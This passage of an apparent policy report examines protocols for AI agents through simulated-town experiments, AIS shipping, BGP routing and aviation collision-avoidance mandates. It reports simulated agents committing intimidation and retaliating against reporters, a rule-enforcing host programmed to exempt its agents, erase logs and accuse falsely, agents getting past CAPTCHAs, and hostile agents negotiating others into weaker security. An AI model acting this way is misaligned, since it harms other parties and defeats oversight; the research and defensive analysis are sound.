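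Signing actions without enforcing any rule made no clear difference to the number of crimes. Three runs with signed records averaged 8.7 crimes and three without averaged 12.3, but the number varied from 0 to 33 between runs of the same kind. No crimes occurred when the rule blocked all four types of crime, but the design guaranteed that result because the software didn't carry out blocked actions.

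In the second study, five runs without penalties produced 191 crimes, compared with 267 under penalties based on witness reports and 260 under penalties based on the signed record. But victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study let victims and witnesses report from anywhere.

| Third study, five runs each | Proof from witnesses | Proof from signed record |
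|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Reports per 100 crimes | 32 | 33 |
| Reports proved | 42% | 92% |

With better proof, the other agents' crimes fell by 61% and Anchor's fell by 15%. The proof itself may have restrained the other agents, but the agents had also been told how reliable it was, so the announcement alone may have caused the change. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

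Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment could not replace prevention in their town, but the penalties were too small for a fair test. By their own rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proved report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proved, the average penalty would be about 69 points, less than the gain. The penalty for a proved report would have had to exceed about 240 points to remove the gain. Even that might not have stopped Anchor, whose profile made conflict a goal in itself.

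The paper also cites a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade outperformed costly penalties and a court, which supports prevention, though in a different setting. But a limited ban may only redirect the harm. In one run where the rule allowed a fixed number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching.

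The fourth study tested what happens when the party enforcing the rules cheats. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform and checked every action. While the host was honest, no crimes occurred. They then programmed it to exempt its own agents, erase their crimes from the log and make false accusations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its own false accusations.

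In the alternative design, each organisation checked every action for itself, and an action took effect only if the other two organisations approved it. The same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this from the design. The agents also had no way to attack CoordX or the program that ran the town, which always carried out the organisations' decisions. In a real repository or shop, whoever controls the servers could ignore those decisions. The other organisations could use their copies of the record to help expose the cheating, but not to stop it.

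## What participants can do about agents that do not take part

A participant often has to deal with agents it can't identify in places where no lock or gateway protects it. How it should treat them depends partly on how likely they are to be harmful.

Suppose that 5% of the agents visiting a site are harmful and that none of these sign their requests. If a fraction *s* of the harmless agents sign, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an unsigned agent is harmful:

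P(harmful, given unsigned) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to 1,000 agents, of which 50 are harmful.

| Harmless agents that sign | Unsigned harmless agents | Unsigned harmful agents | Chance that an unsigned agent is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

At 10% adoption, a missing signature is almost no evidence that an agent is harmful. An unsigned agent is more likely to be harmless than harmful until about 95% of harmless agents sign.

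Even these figures may be too high, because harmful agents can sign too. If half of them did, the 34% would fall to 21%. People's browsers don't sign, so if 9,000 people visit alongside the 1,000 agents, an unsigned visitor has only a 0.6% chance of being a harmful agent, even when 99% of harmless agents sign. A missing signature therefore helps a site only if the site can already tell that the visitor is an agent.

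### Ships that stop broadcasting

Shipping has a similar problem, because many ships, for various reasons, don't broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests AIS as a model for making AI agents visible.

Some non-participants are hiding. Dark Fleet Watch (2026), a site that monitors ships under sanctions, picked up AIS tracking signals from only 90 of 2,115 such ships (4.3%) in the week to 21 September 2026. Some of the others may have been out of range or out of service, so this doesn't show how many had switched off their AIS.

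Other ships switch off AIS for innocent reasons. Fishing crews have long kept their locations secret from competitors, according to Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, warns that a gap in AIS signals alone doesn't prove wrongdoing, as the pseudonymous researcher Beefeater Fella notes in *THE SHADOW FLEET* (2026). *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026) explains that captains near the Strait of Hormuz switch AIS off when they think broadcasting endangers the ship. The officer on duty logs the time, position and reason, which may later help show that the crew wasn't hiding anything illegal. Operators of AI agents could keep a similar log of when their agents went unsigned and why.

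So many fishing vessels have been missing from public tracking that a vessel's absence has not revealed much. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* puts the untracked share at about 75%, and adds that more than 25% of transport and energy vessel activity was also missing from public tracking. The data cover 2017 to 2021, according to Oceana's *Roughly 75% of Industrial Fishing is Currently Undisclosed* (2024), so today's share may differ. Absence is more suspicious where ships have few excuses for it. Spain bans its vessels from switching off public tracking without cause, and in late 2023 it sanctioned 25 of them, with fines of up to €60,000, according to Marine Industry News' *'Dark fleet' of industrial fishing undetectable by authorities*.

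As silence becomes more suspicious, ships with something to hide have more reason to broadcast false information. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes a Russian tanker that transmitted positions about 800 kilometres apart on the same day. False broadcasts seem rare among fishing vessels. Global Fishing Watch estimates that about 1% of the fishing fleet fakes or shares identities and less than 0.01% deliberately broadcasts false positions.

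Radar and satellites can still detect ships that do not broadcast their positions. In 2025, new satellite images nearly tripled the number of vessels that Global Fishing Watch could detect, according to its *Message from the CEO*.

### Recognising agents that do not declare themselves

Websites can also look for agents that don't identify themselves. An AI agent leaves traces in how it connects, what its browser reports and how it types, scrolls and clicks. Three 2026 studies tested whether these traces are enough to recognise an agent: *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria), *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues) and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues). In each study, the researchers built websites, sent known agents to them and trained software to tell the agents from one another and from people.

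| Study | AI agents | People | Traces used | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7, with 1,000 visits each | 56 students, 546 sessions | Browser and behaviour | F1 score of 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | 6, with 30 visits each | 30 | Timing, connection, browser and behaviour | 100% accuracy |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6, plus older automation tools (1,383 visits in all, including people's) | The researchers, on two computers | Network address, connection and browser | 99.3% accuracy |

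The F1 score combines missed detections and wrong identifications, and 1 is perfect.

These results are excellent, but they are weak evidence of how often such software would mistake ordinary people for agents. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues had any such false alarms when they combined all their traces. But Kang and colleagues tested only 30 people, and a method that makes no mistakes on 30 people could still mistake nearly 10% of people for agents. All 30 also used one of the researchers' own laptops, so their connections looked more alike than those of real visitors would. Wang and colleagues tested on about 109 human sessions, which would allow a rate of up to about 3% if the sessions were independent. They probably weren't, because each student contributed several sessions and the researchers describe only an 80–20 split between training and testing. Fayolle and colleagues'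 human visits came from their own two Linux machines, which can't represent the public.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most visitors are people. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors, of whom 200 are undeclared agents and the rest are people, and its software catches 99% of the agents but also flags 1% of the people. It flags 198 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the visitors it flags are people.

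Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues used three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum), and in one experiment they trained the software on two and tested it on the third. When the software used behaviour alone, its F1 score fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traces raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

Recognizing an agent also takes time. Kang and colleagues' software reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests, and Wang and colleagues' needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. A site may not recognize an agent until after the agent has placed a harmful order.

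The traces can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change an agent for all its users overnight. ChatGPT Agent's browser traces changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months. Kang and colleagues did not test their method over time but expect it to need regular updates. Wang and colleagues' software also can't name an agent it wasn't trained on.

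Most of these methods are still experimental. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, Manus was the only one of the seven agents that could not finish the tasks. Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it identifies itself, so the controls mainly penalised an agent for being honest about what it is.

### Refusing, slowing down, limiting or asking

A participant that suspects it is dealing with an unidentified agent needs a fallback rule. The four main options differ in the harm they prevent and the burden they place on harmless non-participants.

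| Fallback rule | Most useful against | Cost to a harmless non-participant |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Any harm that requires access | It can't do the task at all |
| Slow down | Harm in bulk, such as copying a whole site | Its user waits longer |
| Limit what it may do | Harm from a few risky actions, such as payments | It can do only part of the task |
| Ask a human to confirm | Mistakes and hijacked agents | It can't work unattended |

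**Refusing** every unsigned agent is the simplest rule and the harshest. In the earlier example, when 10% of harmless agents sign, a site with this rule turns away 17 harmless agents for each harmful one. When 90% sign, it turns away about two for each harmful one, and when 99% sign, only one for every five. Refusal also gives agents a reason to pass as people, as does the way many sites already treat declared agents.

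**Slowing agents down** has little effect on ordinary users. If a site allows an unidentified agent one request every ten seconds, a shopping trip of 20 pages takes a little over three minutes, but copying 100,000 pages takes nearly 12 days. The limit hardly delays a single fraudulent order. Some sites slow visitors down by making the browser solve a computing puzzle before a page loads. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, one such puzzle stopped simple scraping programs, but all six AI agents got past it.

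**Limiting what an agent can do** works well when a few actions cause most of the harm. A shop can let an unidentified agent browse and fill a basket but not spend more than $50. A code repository can accept changes proposed by such an agent but let only a known developer merge them. The site has to control the risky actions and know in advance which they are.

**Asking a human** works only if the question reaches the right person. An agent's user can catch its mistakes, or notice that hostile text on a web page has hijacked it, but won't stop a fraud they ordered. A shop worried about stolen cards should ask the cardholder, for example through the bank's app. It can't rely on a CAPTCHA to tell people from programs. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence they tested, including a CAPTCHA that stopped most other agents. They also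 warn that adding many such challenges makes sites harder for legitimate visitors to use.

The best rule for unsigned orders can change as adoption grows. Suppose a shop makes $5 on a harmless order and loses $100 on a fraudulent one. Asking the cardholder to confirm stops 90% of the frauds but costs the shop an average of $1 per harmless order, because some customers give up. As before, 5% of agents are harmful and none of them sign. When 10% of harmless agents sign, the shop loses $0.80 on the average unsigned order if it accepts them all and makes $3.23 if it asks for confirmation. When 90% sign, it loses $0.83 per unsigned order even with confirmation, so it should refuse them. The shop should switch from asking to refusing when about 87% of harmless agents sign.

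This calculation counts only the shop's money, not what customers lose when the shop refuses them because their assistants don't support signatures. The shop has little reason to care about those losses. The switching point also depends on how much a site loses to a harmful visit, so a news site that loses only a few cents should admit unsigned readers for much longer.

A participant can instead do the extra work of avoiding conflicts itself. According to Sharma, crews avoid collisions mainly by keeping a lookout, using radar and following the navigation rules, with AIS as an aid. These precautions work whether or not the other ship broadcasts. Similarly, a coding agent can check a file for changes just before writing to it, which takes some time but adds no work for the non-participant.

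### How accepting insecure partners weakens a secure protocol

If a participant accepts any non-participants, attackers may get around its protocol. In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets a participant to use an older, less secure protocol even though a secure one is available. For example, a buying agent might choose the cheapest offer and prefer signed offers only when prices are equal. An impostor can then win with an unsigned offer $1 cheaper than the rest, however many honest sellers sign theirs.

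Internet routing shows how much protection this can take away. The internet's tens of thousands of networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach and by what path. Origin authentication lets a network check that the destination named at the end of a path holds the addresses it is said to hold. Path validation lets it check the whole path. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) assumed that every network already had origin authentication and asked how much path validation would add if only some networks adopted it.

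A path counts as secure only if every network on it has adopted path validation. Adopters must still accept insecure paths, or they would lose contact with everyone else. In the simulated attack, a network uses ordinary BGP to claim a direct link to the victim. Origin authentication doesn't catch this, because the victim does hold its addresses and only the link is false.

Whether an adopter falls for the attack depends on how it ranks security against cost and path length. Networks normally prefer paths through customers, who pay them, then paths through peers, with whom they exchange traffic for free, and last paths through providers, whom they pay. Among paths of the same kind, they choose the shortest. In one example, a web-hosting company has a secure, direct path to Level 3, a large carrier that is also its provider. During the attack, it receives a false path through a peer that is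 longer and insecure but free. The company switches to the false path unless it ranks security above cost.

Lychev and colleagues simulated such attacks on a 2012 map of 39,056 networks. With origin authentication alone, an average of at least 60% of networks kept sending traffic to the real destination, partly because the false claim makes the attacker's path one step longer. The table shows how much path validation could add. The second column comes from a survey of 100 network operators, 29 of whom did not answer this question.

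| Rank of security | Operators who would choose it | Upper limit on networks protected, whoever adopts | Gain when about half of networks adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10% | about 100% | at least 26 points |
| Below cost, above length | 20% | 89% | at least 9.4 points |
| Below cost and length | 41% | 75% | at least 4 points |

The gains in the last column are for attacks on 17 large content providers. For attacks on all destinations, the gain with security ranked first was similar, at about 24 points.

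The ranking that operators preferred therefore protected them least. Lychev and colleagues proved that under the safest ranking, at any level of adoption, a network that normally has a secure path always keeps one during an attack, as long as the attacker isn't already on its normal path.

Signing up the largest networks first hardly helped. When all 13 top carriers and their smallest customers adopted path validation, about 20% of all networks had it, but protection for those adopters rose by less than 0.2 points if they ranked security below cost. Most networks have to pay to reach a top carrier, so an attacker can usually offer a path that looks cheaper. Lychev and colleagues recommend starting with the next tier of networks, although the early gain there was also only about one point.

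Partial adoption made some networks less safe. In one case, a Polish network's provider switched to a secure but longer path. The Polish network hadn't adopted path validation, so it compared lengths and chose the attacker's path, which now looked shorter. Such cases were less common than cases where adoption protected non-adopters. Traffic could also get stuck on an unintended path after a broken link came back if adopters gave security different priorities when choosing paths. Lychev and colleagues therefore advise all networks to give it the same priority.

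The simulation covers one kind of attack, and the survey records what operators said they would do. The map was missing many links between networks, but the overall trends held when the researchers added over 550,000 possible links.

Since then, origin authentication has spread much further than path validation. By 2024, more than half of the routes on the internet had origin records that other networks could check. Engineers published a path validation standard, BGPsec, in 2017, but hardly any networks use it. Engineers have also been developing a lighter check on paths called ASPA, in which each network publishes a list of its providers. Other networks can use these lists to reject many false paths even when some networks on the path don't take part.

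### Agents that negotiate their own protocol

AI agents may be vulnerable to downgrading in a new way, because some designs let them choose a protocol by talking to each other. In the Agent Network Protocol, for example, agents that have never met can use ordinary language to agree on how to communicate. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a hostile agent could claim to have compatibility problems and persuade another agent to accept a less secure format, such as free text instead of structured data. They note that ways to enforce minimum security during such negotiations remain unexplored.

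The routing study suggests that this minimum should not be negotiable. An operator could set it in software that the agent can't override and let the agent bargain only over the rest. The minimum could depend on the stakes. For example, the agent could use free text to ask about opening hours but require signed messages for any payment over $50. It would then lose any deal above that amount with a seller that can't sign, which would rule out many deals while few sellers can. The agent could also remember how each seller has behaved, so that if one that has always signed suddenly asks not to, the agent can stop and check with its user.

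## How aircraft transponders became compulsory

Radar, a good lookout and cautious fallback rules help pilots avoid aircraft that don't take part in a protocol, but they don't prevent every collision. American authorities therefore made participation compulsory, one device at a time and often after a fatal accident. The table gives each rule's original deadlines.

| Equipment | What it does | Rule | Deadline | Who has to carry it |
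|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode C transponder | Answers radar with a code and the altitude | 1988 | mid-1989 to December 1990 | Most aircraft near 138 airports or above 10,000 feet |
| TCAS II | Tells pilots to climb or descend | 1989 | December 1991 | Airliners with more than 30 seats |
| TCAS I | Warns pilots of nearby traffic | 1989 | February 1995 | Airliners with 10 to 30 seats |
| ADS-B Out | Broadcasts the aircraft's position | 2010 | January 2020 | Most aircraft in most controlled airspace |
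| ADS-B In | Receives those broadcasts | Bill before Congress | December 2031 | Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out |

### Two collisions over California

On 25 September 1978, a Boeing 727 descending towards San Diego in clear weather overtook a small Cessna and hit it. All 137 people on the two aircraft and seven on the ground died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172*. Controllers had told each crew about the other aircraft. The 727's crew said they could see the Cessna, so the controller left it to them to stay clear. They lost sight of it and assumed they had passed it. Just before the impact, a computer warned the approach controller that the two flight paths were converging. He didn't pass the warning to the airport tower, which was handling the 727 by then, because he believed the crew could see the Cessna.

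The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the collision mainly on the 727's crew, who had not kept clear of the Cessna or told the controller that they had lost sight of it. It asked the FAA for more radar services near busy airports and less reliance on pilots' eyesight. These recommendations required no new equipment on aircraft.

The second collision put more pressure on aircraft owners. On 31 August 1986, a small private Piper strayed into the controlled airspace around Los Angeles and hit an Aeromexico DC-9 over the suburb of Cerritos, killing 82 people. The Piper's pilot had no permission to enter and wasn't talking to any controller. His transponder was on, and the controller's screen showed at least a small triangle at the plane's position, but the controller said he never saw it. The NTSB asked the FAA to require altitude-reporting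 transponders around busy airports and repeated an earlier request for TCAS on airliners.

The NTSB can recommend rules but can't impose them. Between 1967 and 1987, it sent the FAA 116 recommendations on preventing midair collisions, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In eleven of them, it asked for collision avoidance equipment on aircraft. The FAA proposed a TCAS rule in August 1987, a year after the Cerritos midair collision. That December, Congress passed a law requiring such a rule.

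### Why airliners needed private pilots to take part

TCAS can tell a pilot to climb or descend only if the other aircraft's transponder reports its altitude, through Mode C or the newer Mode S. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the rule implementing the law, notes that TCAS had no other source for this information.

Congress stated in the 1987 Act that the collision avoidance system TCAS would succeed "only to the degree that" other threatening aircraft used altitude-reporting transponders. It therefore ordered the FAA to require both, so airlines had to buy TCAS and many private owners had to buy a transponder. The FAA's 1987 proposal had left TCAS voluntary for private aircraft.

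This arrangement made TCAS useful long before most aircraft had it, but much of the benefit of a transponder goes to people who don't pay for it. A private owner who fits one protects passengers on other aircraft as well as the people on their own.

### How private pilots narrowed the transponder rule

The FAA published its first plan for the transponder rule in February 1988 and scaled it back four months later. The Los Angeles Times reported the changes in *FAA Eases Rule for Small Plane Altitude Radar*.

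| | Earlier rule | February proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airports covered | 27 | 254 | 138 |
| Radius around the 27 largest | – | 40 miles | 30 miles |
| Altitude above which all aircraft need Mode C | 12,500 feet | about 6,000 feet | 10,000 feet |

The FAA received 66,000 letters about the proposal. Owners of crop dusters and antique planes objected that they seldom came near airliners and that the rule would effectively ground many of their aircraft. Some old aircraft have no electrical system to power a transponder. A manufacturers' association called the plan "overkill". The airlines' trade group complained that the FA​A "knuckled under to pressure" and had missed a chance to make collisions much less likely.

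The objectors had a reasonable point about encounters. If crop dusters were 10% of aircraft but accounted for only 0.1% of airliners' encounters, exempting them would lower the share of aircraft participating by ten percentage points but barely affect safety. Measures of adoption should therefore be weighted by encounters, and the final rule roughly followed this principle by concentrating on the busiest airspace.

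The transponder rule had to allow for pilots who got lost. The Piper at Cerritos was in airspace it was not supposed to enter, so a rule that covered only authorised traffic would have missed it. A wide ring around an airport makes it more likely that a stray aircraft will already have a transponder. Private pilots got the radius reduced from 40 to 30 miles, which shrank the area inside each ring by 44%, but the final rule still covered five times as many airports as before.

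### A deadline the FAA could not extend

When the FAA asked for comments on TCAS, half of the 70 people and organisations that replied were worried about the timetable. Twelve asked for four to seven years to install it. Only one, a state official, wanted it sooner. Many also wanted the FAA to wait for the results of airline trials. In one trial, two United Airlines aircraft flew 2,066 hours and received 68 instructions to climb, descend or otherwise avoid another aircraft, about one every 30 hours.

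The FAA replied that the 1987 Act did not allow a later date for large airliners. The Act gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS II and airlines another 30 months to install it. The FAA thought the 18-month deadline was extremely difficult to meet, so it treated the two periods as a single deadline of 48 months. It had discretion over the deadline for smaller airliners, and extended it from the proposed five years to six because no manufacturer had yet built a TCAS I unit.

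Foreign governments and airlines objected that the United States was acting before countries had agreed on technical standards through ICAO. The FAA expected those standards in late 1990. It still applied the rule to foreign airlines, which had to equip the aircraft they flew to the United States even if their own governments didn't require it.

The NTSB first asked for collision avoidance systems in all civil aircraft after a 1969 collision that killed 83 people in Indiana. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in the agency's *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2026) that getting one such system, TCAS, into service took two more decades and an act of Congress.

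### Nine years' notice and a $500 rebate

A transponder replies only when radar queries it. An aircraft with ADS-B Out finds its own position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude and speed. In 2010 the FAA issued a rule requiring ADS-B Out from 1 January 2020 in most controlled airspace, including all airspace above 10,000 feet and the areas around busy airports. The rule exempted some aircraft that had never had an electrical system, such as balloons and gliders.

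Aircraft owners in the United States can choose between two radio frequencies for ADS-B Out, which could have split them into groups that couldn't detect each other. To prevent this, ground stations repeat broadcasts from each frequency on the other. They also broadcast the positions of nearby aircraft that have a transponder but no ADS-B Out. Pilots with receivers can therefore see many non-participants, but only where radar and ground stations cover both aircraft.

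The long notice didn't persuade most private owners to equip early, even though the FAA also offered $500 rebates for 20,000 owners. By mid-2019, six months before the deadline, only 44% of the general aviation aircraft expected to equip had done so. General aviation covers civil flying outside the airlines, from hobby flying to business jets.

The rebate could account for at most 20,000 installations, at a cost of $10 million. It probably caused fewer, because some owners who claimed it would have bought the equipment anyway. If 100,000 aircraft were expected to equip, 44,000 had done so by mid-2019, at least 24,000 of them without a rebate.

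The rebate's effect is hard to separate from the deadline's because every owner who considered the rebate also faced the deadline. Without a deadline, an owner who must spend $2,500 on the equipment and values the added safety at $500 would still be $1,500 worse off for buying, even with a $500 rebate. But if continuing to fly near busy airports is worth $5,000 to that owner, the deadline alone makes the purchase worthwhile, and the rebate mainly affects when the owner buys. Earlier purchases still help because they spread repair shops' work over more months and make more aircraft visible sooner.

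Even the equipage rate after the deadline would not cleanly measure the deadline's effect. The 44% is a share of the aircraft that were forecast to equip, and owners could also comply by staying out of the airspace where the rule applied. A higher rate in 2020 could therefore reflect more installations or fewer owners who still wanted access. The mid-2019 figure shows that the rebate and nearly a decade's notice had not been enough to equip most of these aircraft by then, but it doesn't show how many owners were waiting for the last few months.

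By contrast, the FAA encouraged aircraft owners to install ADS-B In receivers, which let pilots see the broadcasts of other aircraft, but never required them. Some airlines chose to install them anyway. American Airlines equipped more than 300 Airbus A321s and reported that ADS-B In made their arrivals more efficient in two trials with the FAA. But the regional jet flying under American's name that collided with a helicopter near Washington in 2025 had no receiver.

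### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's transponder was answering radar, so the controller could see it and the jet's TCAS could detect it. But the helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, and the jet could not have received it.

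The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19.5 seconds before impact. The warning didn't indicate where to look, and PSA, the airline operating the jet, had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on such a warning alone. TCAS issued no instruction to climb because it doesn't issue such instructions to descending aircraft below 900 feet. Engineers had set this limit to prevent false alarms from aircraft waiting on the ground. Nobody lowered it, although Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground.

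The NTSB simulated what the jet's crew would have heard from an ADS-B In system with spoken alerts. The first alert, 59 seconds before impact, would have reported traffic straight ahead, three miles away, below them and descending. A second would have followed 35 seconds before impact. The crew would have known about the helicopter earlier, but the simulation does not show whether they would have avoided it. They were busy with the landing, and the system would have given them information without an instruction.

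Other simulations tested equipment that can give instructions. ACAS Xa, the airliner version of TCAS's successor, would have warned the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did but, like TCAS, would not have told them what to do. When the NTSB simulated ACAS Xa with instructions enabled down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. A version for helicopters, still under development, reduced the risk by more than half when fitted to the Black Hawk alone. These results apply to one accident, and the lower limit might cause more false alarms elsewhere.

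The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast from the helicopter did not contribute to the collision. The jet had no receiver, so a broadcast would have given its crew no extra warning, and the controller already had the helicopter on radar. A receiver on the jet could have been useful even without the helicopter's broadcast, because ground stations can relay the position of an aircraft that has only a transponder.

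The helicopter pilots had a form of ADS-B In on their tablets, which could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact. But they had probably strapped the tablets to their thighs, and the sound didn't reach their helmets. They were flying low at night with night vision goggles, so the NTSB thought they were unlikely to be checking the tablets for traffic.

As at San Diego in 1978, the controller had relied on one crew's report that they could see the other aircraft. The helicopter's instructor pilot said twice that they had traffic in sight and asked to keep clear visually. The NTSB also criticised the design of the helicopter route, the controllers' workload and the FAA's use of its safety data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airplanes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. Most of these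 were not near-collisions, but the FAA had the data and didn't recognise the danger.

### Helicopters that were silent without anyone noticing

The FAA lets government aircraft stop broadcasting ADS-B Out on sensitive missions. The Army brigade that flew the helicopter had turned this exception into its general practice on missions, and it told crews not to change transponder settings in flight.

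The crew appear to have tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to Mode S, which should also have started ADS-B Out. Another incorrect setting prevented the broadcast. McKenny (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported that the helicopter had no history of broadcasting and that seven others in the same battalion had not broadcast since 2023. The Army didn't know, because its procedures did not include regular checks.

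Any survey of installed equipment would have counted these eight helicopters as participants. Anyone comparing the battalion's flights with the broadcasts that ground stations received could have found the fault, but nobody did until after the accident.

### The dispute over compulsory receivers

The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, it made a narrower request that covered air tour operators in busy areas. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing ADS-B requirements were adequate. After the Washington collision, an FAA official told the NTSB that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever it required ADS-B Out.

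In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included such a requirement. The House prepared its own bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that it couldn't support the ALERT Act as introduced, partly because the bill didn't require receivers on all aircraft that had to broadcast. The House passed its bill in April, and the two chambers then spent months negotiating.

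#### Cost

Homendy told senators that a receiver for a small aircraft costs a few hundred dollars and works with a phone or tablet and a headset. At $400 each, receivers for 100,000 aircraft would cost $40 million. She counted 281 deaths since 2008, or about 16 a year, in accidents and incidents involving a midair collision or a loss of safe distance between aircraft. If the receivers prevented a quarter of those deaths, they would save about four lives a year. That would cost $10 million per life in the first year and much less over the equipment's lifetime.

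These figures are for the cheapest installation, which is also the least reliable. The NTSB says in its report that portable displays can't replace displays built into the cockpit, and the Black Hawk's tablets illustrate why. Built-in systems cost more, and Homendy gave no price for them. She said the technology is available, and American's A321s have it, but according to the NTSB, manufacturers offered no installed ADS-B In hardware for the type of jet in the collision.

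#### Military exceptions

The rules for military flights were among the last points negotiators settled. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that by mid-November lawmakers had agreed on ADS-B In but not on the military provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the final bill would stop the military from using the sensitive-mission exception for routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials. The FAA would review exceptions every year, and auditors would check whether agencies complied.

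A small exemption can matter a great deal if the exempt aircraft often fly where traffic is heaviest. Army helicopters around Washington shared narrow routes with hundreds of daily airline flights, so each helicopter had far more encounters with other aircraft than a crop duster in Kansas would.

#### Landing fees

ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's identity, which airports can use to bill its owner. More than 100 American airports have signed up for a billing service that uses ADS-B data, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association accepts that airports may charge fees but objects to their using a safety tool to collect them. Airports reply that pilots already owe these fees and that the money pays for safety projects.

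An airport association's president told senators in June 2026 that some pilots have threatened to switch ADS-B off to avoid landing fees (Ryan, 2026, *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*). This would usually be illegal, because pilots must keep ADS-B Out on once an aircraft has it. But even modest fees can outweigh an incentive to adopt it. A pilot who pays $10 per landing and lands 50 times a year spends as much in fees that year as a $500 rebate provides.

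Louisiana banned this kind of billing for small private aircraft in June 2026, joining Florida and Montana. Airports can still collect fees in other ways. After Florida's ban, the city of Kissimmee proposed using cameras to identify aircraft, as Ryan reported in *Kissimmee Proposes Cameras After ADS-B Billing Ban* (2026). The cameras would cost the city money, but pilots could not avoid them by switching off a safety device.

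The House bill would have stopped airports from using ADS-B data to collect fees without the owner's consent, but the Senate bill had no such provision. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) covers the final deal without mentioning fees, so it is unclear whether the deal includes the restriction.

Congressional leaders announced that deal on 7 December 2026. It would require aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to also carry and use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031, and larger aircraft would need built-in systems. The bill was ready for a vote, but neither chamber had passed the final text. Walsh reported that both were expected to consider it as part of a larger package before the end of the year. President Trump would then have to sign it.

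### What carries over to AI agents

The pairing of transponders with TCAS is probably aviation's most useful precedent for AI agents. Regulators required many aircraft to carry transponders, which make them visible, and a smaller group to carry TCAS, which helps them avoid collisions. In a shared code repository, every agent could list the files it is changing, while the large operators' agents do the harder work of detecting overlaps and rearranging their plans. Small operators would then need to support only a simple message format, and the large operators' agents would immediately be safer.

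As with the silent Black Hawks, an operator may believe its agents sign their requests when a wrong setting has disabled the signatures. The receiving websites could detect this, but only if someone compares the requests that arrive with what the operator says it sends.

The use of transponder data to charge landing fees is a warning for identification protocols such as Web Bot Auth. If shops use signatures to charge agents higher prices, or publishers use them mainly to send bills, operators will have less reason to sign their agents' requests. Many sites already refuse agents that identify themselves honestly but without proof. Bans on secondary uses could help, but they are harder to enforce on thousands of websites than on a few hundred airports.

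### Where the comparison with aviation fails

The FAA writes the rules for American aviation, certifies the equipment and runs air traffic control. These powers let it require foreign airlines to carry TCAS despite their objections, since they needed access to American airspace. No comparable authority controls entry to the web. The owner of a large repository or marketplace can set conditions for agents that use it, but those conditions apply only on its own systems.

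Controlled airspace also has boundaries, and radar covers much of it. Controllers can often detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing, and accident investigators can reconstruct its path. An AI agent working on a private copy of a program may leave no public trace until it submits the result. A website's operator may never detect an agent that passes for a person's browser.

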